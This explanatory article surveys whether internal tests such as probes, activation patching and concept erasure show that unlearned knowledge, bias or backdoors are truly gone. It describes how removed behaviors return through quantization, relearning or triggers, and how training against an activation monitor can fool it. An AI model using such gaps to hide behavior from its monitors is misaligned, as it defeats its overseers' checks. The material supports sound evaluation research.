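# Does internal evidence that a behavior was removed from an AI model predict that it will stay absent?

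## What does it mean to say a behavior was removed from a model?

Removing a behavior from an AI model means changing a trained model so that it stops doing something unwanted. The target may be gender bias, hazardous or private knowledge, refusal of requests, or a backdoor, which is a behavior someone trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers could train a new model without the data that produced the behavior, but that is usually too expensive for large models. They edit the existing model instead, and then need to know whether the edit worked.

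To check whether a behavior is gone, testers can prompt the model and read its replies, but they cannot try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The model may therefore be able to behave worse than testers find by prompting, so researchers also look inside the network. Internal evidence is any measurement of a model's activations or weights, rather than its outputs, that someone offers as proof of removal.

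### Weights, layers and activations

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, then revises those lists in a series of layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the list at one layer and one token position, and the residual stream as the series of activations at that position from the first layer to the last. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to select the next token.

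Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. Weights are the numbers the layers use to revise those activations. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning adjusts them through further, usually short, training on a smaller set of examples.

A behavior is what the model does on the inputs it gets. A capability is what it could do, given the right prompt or a small change to its weights. A representation is the information its activations carry, whether or not its output depends on that information. A representation can remain when the behavior is absent. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments which found that a model told to keep a fact secret may never state it, even though the fact can still be read from its middle layers.

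### Erased, suppressed, gated

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and fine-tuned language models on the result. Because the authors are fictitious, the models can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Unlearning should remove the influence of the forget set, which covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and preserve the influence of the retain set, which covers the others. One of the fictitious authors was born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. Suppose a developer runs an unlearning method, asks the model for this author's full name, and no longer gets it.

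The knowledge may be erased, so that nothing in the weights links the birthplace and date to the name any more. Anyone who wants the model to give the name then has to teach it that link again.

The knowledge may instead be suppressed, meaning the link is still present but something between it and the output blocks it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the mechanism in a network small enough to inspect completely. One output keeps a useful score for its target, but the score is below the threshold at which the output switches on. Restoring a single number partly exposes it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a larger case, using the question about the author from Kuwait City. When the researchers supplied the answer sentence up to the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly with high accuracy. Unlearning had mostly disabled the stock wording of the answer and had little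 effect on the name.

A third possibility is that the knowledge is gated, meaning that the model still has it but uses it only in a particular context. For example, the model might give the name only when the prompt contains a certain code word. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, study a model that complies with malicious requests when a trigger is present and rejects them otherwise. A gated behavior returns in the right context, without anyone having to get around a block or damage it, as they would with a suppressed behavior. In all other contexts, the activations may show no sign of the gated behavior.

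Suppression and full erasure are idealized cases. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a grade between them, in which the internal traces are weaker but not gone.

### The retain model as the standard of absence

Researchers usually judge whether a behavior is absent by comparing the model with a retain model, a reference model trained only on the retain set. They need this reference because a model never trained on the author from Kuwait City will probably still answer with a plausible wrong name, and it will assign the right one a small but unremarkable probability. Maini and colleagues base their measure of forgetting on this comparison. For each question, they divide the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true answer, correcting for length. They then test statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from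 those of a retain model.

An unlearned model can miss this standard by making the forgotten text either too likely or too unlikely. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods that lower the probability of the forgotten text with methods that steer the model back toward its state before it learned the text. At equal forgetting, the first group ended about twice as far as the second from the output distribution of a model retrained without the text. Those methods made the text much less likely than the retrained model did, which distorts the output distribution without bringing the model closer to true absence.

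Even the retraining standard guarantees only that the deleted examples had no influence on the model, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still generate something like Spiderman by generalizing from the rest of its training data.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that no longer recognized a class of pictures. They inserted the original model's internal features for that class into a middle layer and measured how often the classifiers recognized the class again. One classifier had started from a general pretrained network and been trained only on the retained classes. Its accuracy on the missing class, birds, rose from zero to more than 95%. The researchers conclude that features from pretraining had persisted, but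 the test also amplifies the inserted features tenfold, so part of the recovery may come from the insertion itself. Under either explanation, a recovery score means little until a model trained only on the retained classes has been given the same test.

### The internal tests

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether they carry some piece of information. The tester collects activations for labeled texts, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that probes could still identify texts from the forget set after every major unlearning method they tried. They call this shallow unlearning. A result is clean if the probe does no better than it would on a retain model, but this shows only that this kind of classifier,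 with this training data, did not find the information at this layer. A probe's accuracy depends on the choice of classifier and dataset, yet researchers have often taken low accuracy to mean that the information is absent or unusable, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*. High accuracy, in turn, does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations directly through the model's final output layer to rank the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped at that point. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer. If the author's name ranks low at every layer, no layer holds the name in a form that the output layer can read directly. The information may still be there in another form that later layers translate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson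 and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in causal terms, saying that the lens measures an activation's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run or model, to test what the replaced part causes. Lincroft and colleagues give the model a sentence that places the Colosseum in Rome and swap in an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, adapt the method to removal with three models: the full model, which knows the answer, the retain model and the unlearned model. They proceed as follows:

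1. They patch one layer's activations from the retain model into the full model and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call the drop Δ(retain).
2. They do the same with activations from the unlearned model, which gives Δ(unlearned).
3. They divide Δ(unlearned) by Δ(retain), cap the ratio between 0 and 1, and average over the layers where the retain model made a difference, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ(retain).

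A score of 0 means that the full model can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means that those activations help it no more than the retain model's do. A score of 1 applies only to the prompts and token positions that the testers patched. Scores can vary widely within one model. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", the average was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and 0.025 for people's names.

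Circuit analysis is used to find the path through a model's components that computes some behavior, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as a circuit. Analysts find circuits by patching components one at a time, or by attribution, which estimates each component's share in an output, often from gradients (how steeply the output changes as the component changes). A clean result after an edit means that the known circuit no longer contributes to the behavior, but the model may have other routes to it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that circuit-finding methods handle backup components poorly, that gradients give only a first approximation, and that a circuit that describes average performance on a task well may describe individual cases badly.

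Direction ablation deletes the component of a model's activations along one chosen direction. For an activation *a* and a direction *u* of length one, the new activation is *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*. Zhong and Raghunathan use this operation to steer backdoored models back toward normal behavior. If the behavior stops, the direction was necessary for it on the tested prompts. Measuring along *u* afterward will always give zero, because the formula removes that component and leaves the thousands of other directions in a large model unchanged. Concept erasure, a related, more general method, edits representations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen attribute, such as gender, from them.

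The last family compares model weights. The standard version, described in *Unrolling SGD* (2021), measures the straight-line distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a retrained one. A small distance suggests that the unlearned model is close to one that never learned the behavior. Other researchers measure the distance from the original model, because they expect the behavior to be harder to restore when the weights have moved farther. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that this distance doesn't show which weights moved, so random damage can look like thorough removal. Zhong and Raghunathan break the difference in weights into its strongest directions, which they find correspond to newly acquired behaviors. All of these comparisons describe the size or shape of an edit, so any conclusion about what the model does on a given input is a further inference.

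### How a behavior can return

"Out of distribution" means under conditions that differ from those in which the developers removed the behavior and checked that it was gone. Some of these shifts change only the input. The mildest is a paraphrase. Maini and colleagues worried that unlearning might change a model's answers only to particular questions and others close to them. A new context puts the same request into a different setting, such as a long conversation or another task. A trigger is the specific input that opens a gate. A jailbreak is an input designed, by hand or by automated search, to get around a model's safeguards.

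Other shifts change the model. Quantization, for example, saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a few levels (16 at 4 bits). *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged and changed the weights by about 0.00003 on average, while the 4-bit levels were roughly 0.27 apart. Almost every weight therefore rounded to the same value as before unlearning, and the forgotten knowledge returned.

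Further training can also bring back a removed behavior, even when the training material is harmless. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained forgotten biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on general-purpose text, and that recovery was stronger when the new text overlapped more with the forgotten text. Researchers call this benign relearning. In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the edited model further to see whether the removed behavior returns faster than a model that never had it would learn it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of knowledge graphs, uses a retrained model given the same additional training as the reference. Relearning tests are one kind of tampering test, in which testers change a model's activations or weights, not only its prompts, to see what comes back.

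An internal test either finds a residue of the behavior or comes back clean, and after a later shift the behavior either returns or stays absent. The table below shows the four possible combinations. Much of the work on shallow unlearning belongs in the bottom row, where the test found a residue. If the behavior then returns, the removal failed, but the residue was evidence that it might. Doubt about internal evidence as a predictor comes from the upper right cell, where the test was clean and the behavior returned anyway. How serious that doubt is depends on the proportion of clean results that were followed by a return, which requires counting all the cases in the top row.

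| | Behavior stays absent under the shift | Behavior returns under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal test clean** | Erasure, or a block or gate that this shift did not open | **False assurance: the case in question** |
| **Internal test not clean** | A residue that the model does not use, or that this shift did not reach | Incomplete removal, which the test detected |

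## How can a model look clean inside and still have the behavior?

Every internal test applies one kind of measurement to chosen activations or weights, usually on a limited set of inputs, so a clean result rules out only what that measurement could have detected in the parts and inputs tested.

### The probe is too weak

Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in an activation by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and use the total to predict a class, such as the gender of the person a text describes. A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is, and researchers usually train probes with convex losses, for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the predictions behind it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, which ignores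 the activation, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

The first half of the proof shows that if all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class. The second half shows that if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the class means must be equal.

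Suppose one class contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns zero weight on both coordinates and performs at chance. (Some lines still classify three of the four points correctly, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex loss, but no line classifies all four.) The product of the coordinates, however, is 1 throughout the first class and −1 throughout the second, so a probe that can compute this product separates the classes perfectly.

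LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues derive from the theorem, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions in which they covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. It would not change these four points, because their covariance with the label is already zero. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could still use the product.

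He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same gap using photographs of faces. They ran the photographs through four vision models and used LEACE to erase attributes from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

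Belrose and colleagues suggest that deep networks may not need nonlinear erasure, because interpretability research often finds that networks encode features in linear subspaces. The face experiment is consistent with this, because it shows only that the attribute can still be read, not that a model would use it. But anyone who relies on a linear probe has to assume that the model cannot use information the probe misses.

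Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to erase the nonlinear signal too. Some older methods mapped the activations into a larger feature space and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear probes in that space. Their method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a general measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations match across classes, not only the mean. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to turn each activation into a code that is independent of the concept but can be combined with the concept's label to reconstruct the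 activation.

The table compares these methods on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labeled with gender and profession, using activations from the language model BERT. Guessing gender gives 53.5% accuracy. Profession accuracy shows how much other information survived. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, whose setup may differ from Saillenfest and Lemberger's in its details.

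| Erasure method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

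On this benchmark, the best method closes most of the gap with a moderate tradeoff. On activations from a LLaMA model, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%. They prove that erasure is complete if the code is fully independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, but training may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that the remaining information is independent of the concept, and profession is not independent of gender.

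A low score also applies only to the probes the researchers tried. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erases concepts in rounds and retrains its probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information that remains after an edit has removed the easiest signal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

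### The probe reads a correlate

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If most nurses in the training data are women, a probe for gender can use features of profession, and a removal method that follows the probe will then edit those features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use such correlated features even when the gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy. The proof assumes that training favors a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. If the profession features agree with gender on those examples, giving them some weight widens the margin.

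One of the methods they study is iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, *p* for profession and *g* for gender, and a fair classifier checks only whether the first coordinate is positive. If the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of the pure gender direction (0, 1), deleting it changes the first coordinate from *p* to 0.64*p* − 0.48*g*. Two people with the same profession value, 0.5, and gender values of 1 and −1 now have first coordinates of −0.16 and 0.80. The classifier puts them in different professions, so the removal has made a fair classifier use gender.

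Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers trained not to use the concept. In one experiment, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. Researchers commonly stop removal when it begins to lower task accuracy. At that point, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Further rounds destroyed the features the classifier needed for its task, so its accuracy fell to 50%.

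In the extreme case, the probe gives no weight to the concept's own features. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched, but the same probe now detects nothing.

LEACE uses the difference between two class means instead of a trained probe, but that difference also includes everything else that differs between the classes. He et al. tested LEACE on chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in about 88% of the images that showed a chest tube and in 11% of the others. Erasing the tube from one model's embeddings reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the erasure, the probe detected collapsed lungs more easily in images with a tube. Afterward, it detected them less easily in those images, so the erasure reversed the bias instead of removing it.

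### A fixed probe misses a rotated representation

Further training can move information to a different direction without weakening it. Suppose a feature takes the values (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a probe reads the first coordinate. If training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, the values become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now reads zero for both, although they are as far apart as before. If the next layer's weights rotate by the same angle, the model's output does not change. The logit lens is also a fixed decoder, so it can miss information in the same way.

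Two edits can delete the same linear information from a model's activations but arrange the rest differently. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a linear classifier retrained after either edit makes the same predictions, provided training doesn't penalize large weights. A classifier that keeps its old weights will typically make different predictions after the two edits. A fixed probe's accuracy can therefore fall either because the information is gone or because the probe no longer matches the activations. Retraining the probe on the edited model helps distinguish these cases, which matters because unlearning can rotate representations.

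### The model has backups

An ablation test deletes a component and measures what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes self-repair, in which later components compensate for a deleted one. In the paper's toy model, the output is the sum of two components, *y* = *x* + *f*. The first component, *x*, normally equals the input *u*. The second, *f*, is 0 as long as *x* equals *u*, and becomes *u* if someone changes *x*. With an input of 3, the intact model has *x* = 3 and *f* = 0, so *y* = 3. If a tester deletes *x* by setting it to 0, *f* becomes 3 and the output is still 3.

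They contrast this with a model in which *f* = −*x*, so the second component always cancels the first and the output is 0 whether or not the tester deletes *x*. Deleting *x* doesn't change the output of either model, but only the first model passes the input on to its output. McGrath and colleagues found that these simple equations describe behavior in real language models surprisingly well. Rushing and Nanda also studied the effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

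Suppose a developer deletes *x* to remove a behavior and then confirms that *x* contributes nothing. The check passes, but the backup, *f*, still produces the behavior. A circuit analysis of the intact model may have missed *f*, because *f* contributes nothing until *x* is gone. Prompting the edited model would expose a backup that fully replaces *x*, but it could miss one that takes over only on prompts the developer didn't try.

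In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in unablated models. In five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular directions and −1 means opposite ones. This pattern developed during pretraining and did not appear in the GPT-2 and Phi models. When the researchers altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. What a test finds at one layer may therefore not persist to the next, and deleting a contribution also changes how later layers respond.

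### Fine-tuning adds a thin change

Developers often remove a behavior by fine-tuning, which can leave the mechanism behind it in place. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning changes models trained on tasks with explicit rules. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and typically added a minimal transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper. The wrapper made the capabilities seem to have changed. When the researchers fine-tuned the models again on a task that needed an old capability, the models began using it after only a few gradient steps (small weight updates).

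If a wrapper hides a capability, whether a probe finds it depends on where in the network the probe reads. Suppose an early layer computes an answer and a late layer multiplies it by zero. A probe can find the answer before the multiplication but not after it. Training only has to change that one factor to restore the answer, whereas a model without the early computation would have to learn all of it. Similarly, the network in *Hidden not Deleted* kept a useful score below its output's threshold.

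Jain and colleagues warn that practitioners can accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for a superficially unrelated task. In controlled tasks, they found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's capabilities. This finding doesn't prove that any particular removal left the underlying capability in place, but it is a reason to suspect this when a short round of fine-tuning produced the clean result.

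### The test data lacks the relevant context

A gated behavior may leave no trace in the recorded activations unless one of the test inputs triggers it. A more powerful probe would not help, because those activations contain no information about the behavior.

Even when the test data include the relevant context, pooling it with other contexts can hide the difference between the classes. In the four-point example, the points whose first coordinate is 1 have a second coordinate of 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so a linear probe separates the classes perfectly on those points. The pattern is reversed for the points whose first coordinate is −1, so the two patterns cancel when a tester pools all four points.

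Pooling also hid information in the chest X-rays. After He and colleagues had erased the chest tube, probes that saw only the embeddings could still detect it among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure. With all diagnoses pooled, the probes reached 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

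He and colleagues prove that some of this leakage is unavoidable for linear information. The covariance between the embeddings and the tube label is the sum of two parts. One is the average covariance within the diagnosis groups. The other arises because the groups differ both in their mean embeddings and in how often a tube is present. LEACE makes the sum zero. If the embeddings still carry a linear signal of the diagnosis, the second part is not zero, so the first has to cancel it. The tube then remains linearly detectable within at least one group.

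The paper's alternative method erases information about the tube within each group. Nonlinear probes still detected the tube within groups with a score of 0.767, so the method fixed the averaging problem but not the weakness of linear erasure. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

### The removal was optimized against the test

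A test provides little evidence of removal if the removal method targets that test. He et al. fit LEACE to a set of face embeddings, then trained and scored a linear probe on the same embeddings. The probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. The equal-means theorem guarantees this score whatever else the embeddings contain, so the score gives no information about new data or other probes.

Adversarial removal trains a probe to read the concept while training the model to defeat the probe and still do its main task. Kumar and colleagues compare a model that removes the concept with one that still depends on it. Under their assumptions, the probe can be exactly as accurate on the second model as on the first, and the second can have a wider margin on the main task. With some further assumptions, training favors the second model.

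Their experiments are consistent with this. In two sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce how much classifiers relied on the author's gender or race. In a third dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. The classifier's reliance on negation fell but stayed well above zero. The probe's accuracy stopped near the level that the correlation between task and concept would produce by itself, so it would have been about the same if the concept had been gone.

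More generally, training a model to satisfy a monitor of its activations can change what the monitor reads without changing the behavior.

### A probe can find a concept that the model does not use

Internal tests can also err in the other direction, by finding information that the model does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how much the model's performance changes. In BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

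Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully removing the information, and its effect on BERT's word predictions was largest at layer 6. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, and its effect was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. Linear probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers, where removing the information with LEACE had little effect on the predictions.

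Amnesic probing can also lead observers to conclude that a classifier used a concept when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues showed that nullspace projection lowers the accuracy of classifiers that never used the concept, because it also damages task features correlated with it. Researchers often compare the result with deleting a random subspace of the same size, which controls for the number of deleted dimensions but not for damage to correlated features.

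A probe that still finds a concept after removal therefore doesn't prove that the removal failed. For sentence length, Kumar and colleagues could test directly whether the model used the concept, by changing it in the input text and measuring how much the prediction changed. They note that for most sensitive concepts, it is not possible to know what to change in the text.

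## Does debiasing seen in the representations hold on new tasks?

Researchers usually test whether a model uses gender or race by changing a stand-in for it, such as the name on a resume, or by comparing the model's error rates between groups. They have compared these results with internal measurements of the same models for word embeddings, fine-tuned classifiers and language models that screen job applicants. The two kinds of measurement agree in some of these settings but not in others.

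### Deleting the gender direction from word embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector, which stays the same in every sentence. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors pick up stereotypes too. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used an embedding to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and the answer was "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

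bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

Their method, hard debiasing, sets the projection on a gender direction to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Both methods reduced the bias score substantially, and the embeddings still performed well on standard tests of word similarity.

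Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* that these methods mostly hid the bias. Suppose "nurse" is (−2, 5, 1) and "receptionist" is (−2, 4, 1), where the first coordinate is the gender direction. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, 5, 1) and (0, 4, 1). Neither word leans toward "she" any longer, but the two are the same distance apart as before. Most pairs of words keep their similarity in this way, so words with the same stereotype stay close together.

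To measure this, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half biased toward male and half toward female, and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two clusters without gender labels. After hard debiasing, the clusters still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. For the embeddings of Zhao and colleagues, the clusters matched for 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary embeddings trained on the same text. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of the new words after hard debiasing and 96.5% for the embeddings of Zhao and colleagues.

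The bias score was low only because both methods targeted it directly. Neither method targeted a word's neighbors, which still reflected the bias. After hard debiasing, the share of male-biased words among a profession's neighbors correlated with that profession's original bias at 0.61, down from 0.75. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a resume classifier could learn to prefer men from the remaining cues, but they based this prediction about behavior on another internal measurement and did not test an application.

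### Association scores and bias in applications

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant et al., 2020) tested whether an internal bias score predicts bias in an application. The paper used the most common score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT takes two sets of target words, such as career and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. For each target word, it subtracts the average cosine similarity to the female words from the average similarity to the male words. It then subtracts the family words' average result from the career words' average result and divides by the standard deviation across all the target words. A large positive score means the embedding places career words closer to male words and family words closer to female words.

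The researchers needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they made some less biased and others more biased than normal. They did this by removing stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving word vectors together or apart after training. They avoided methods that only delete a gender direction, because they expected those to lower WEAT without changing the application. They then built applications on top of each embedding, kept the embedding frozen, and measured how much precision and recall differed between groups. The applications were coreference resolution, which decides whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

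WEAT did not correlate consistently with application bias across the experiments. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings but not significant for fastText, which builds word vectors partly from word fragments. In English hate speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers edited the vectors and negative when they edited the training text. The pooled data showed no relationship.

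Part of the failure came from the scores measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with target and attribute words taken from the application tests. Correlations with bias in coreference resolution were then moderate to high, but those for hate speech detection stayed near zero. Matching the words helped where the application's errors depended on the associations between those words, as they do in coreference resolution. For example, a system that links "she" less readily to "farmer" than to "nurse" makes the mistakes that the test counts.

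In recent language models, too, the strength of an association may not predict its effect on decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to divide 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status for a person with a given Chilean surname. The models then scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high-status outcomes than common surnames, yet its applicant scores hardly differed. Across the models, the strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20 (*p* = 0.63), though eight models are too few for a precise estimate. The study measured associations in the models' answers rather than their activations, so it is only an analogy for internal evidence. It also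 shows that a strong association can have little effect on decisions, a possibility Gonen and Goldberg did not test.

### A probe that predicted which bias would return

WEAT was designed for fixed word vectors. For models like BERT, whose activations vary with the text, a tester can measure how easily a probe predicts gender from the activations on the task's own texts. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They debiased the training data for an application and then checked how the representations had changed, reversing the usual order of editing the representations and then checking the application.

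Their main task was to predict professions from the biographies in Bias in Bios. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, with a linear classification layer on top, on four versions of the data:

- The original data, in which, for example, only 15% of the software engineers are women.
- Subsampled data, from which they dropped biographies until each profession had as many women as men.
- Oversampled data, in which they repeated biographies to reach the same balance.
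- Scrubbed data, without first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".

The probe used minimum description length, which accounts for both how accurate a probe becomes and how much data it needs. The method can be pictured as a sender transmitting the gender label of every biography to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender first transmits a small batch at one bit per label, since neither side can predict the labels yet, and both sides train the same probe on it. The next batch then takes fewer bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. After each batch, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. In this study the training portions grew in steps from 2% of the data to all of it.

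Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. If 10,000 labels take 10,000 bits without a probe and 2,500 with one, compression is 4. If two probes end up equally accurate, the one that needs fewer examples to get there achieves higher compression. A value near 1 means the activations barely help predict gender.

To test whether the debiasing would last, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned language model, discarded its classification layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced data. Someone who downloads a debiased model and trains a new output layer on their own data does much the same. Freezing the language model keeps its activations unchanged, so any bias that returns must rely on information they already contained.

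The table shows two measures of bias. The first is the correlation between the percentage of women in a profession and the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap, which is the share of women in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the share of men. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises linearly with the percentage of women. The second measure is the sufficiency gap. Among the people the classifier assigns to a profession, it measures how far the true professions of the women and of the men differ from those of the whole group.

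| Training data | Compression of gender | TPR-gap correlation before retraining | TPR-gap correlation after | Sufficiency gap before | Sufficiency gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

The subsampled model's outputs were by far the least biased. But gender was about as easy to extract from its activations as from those of the model without debiasing (the difference was not statistically significant), and retraining the last layer brought back most of the bias. The scrubbed model had the least extractable gender and regained the least bias. After retraining, the subsampled and scrubbed models had almost the same TPR-gap correlation, so on that metric compression (the measure of how extractable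 gender is) predicted how much bias returned but not which model would end up less biased. On the sufficiency gap, it predicted both.

Another experiment explains how subsampling could change the outputs so much. The researchers froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a linear classification layer on top of it. The TPR-gap correlation was 0.84 when they trained this layer on the original data and 0.16 when they trained it on subsampled data, although RoBERTa's activations were identical. A single layer can therefore produce most of the apparent debiasing by learning not to use gender, and another layer can learn to use it again.

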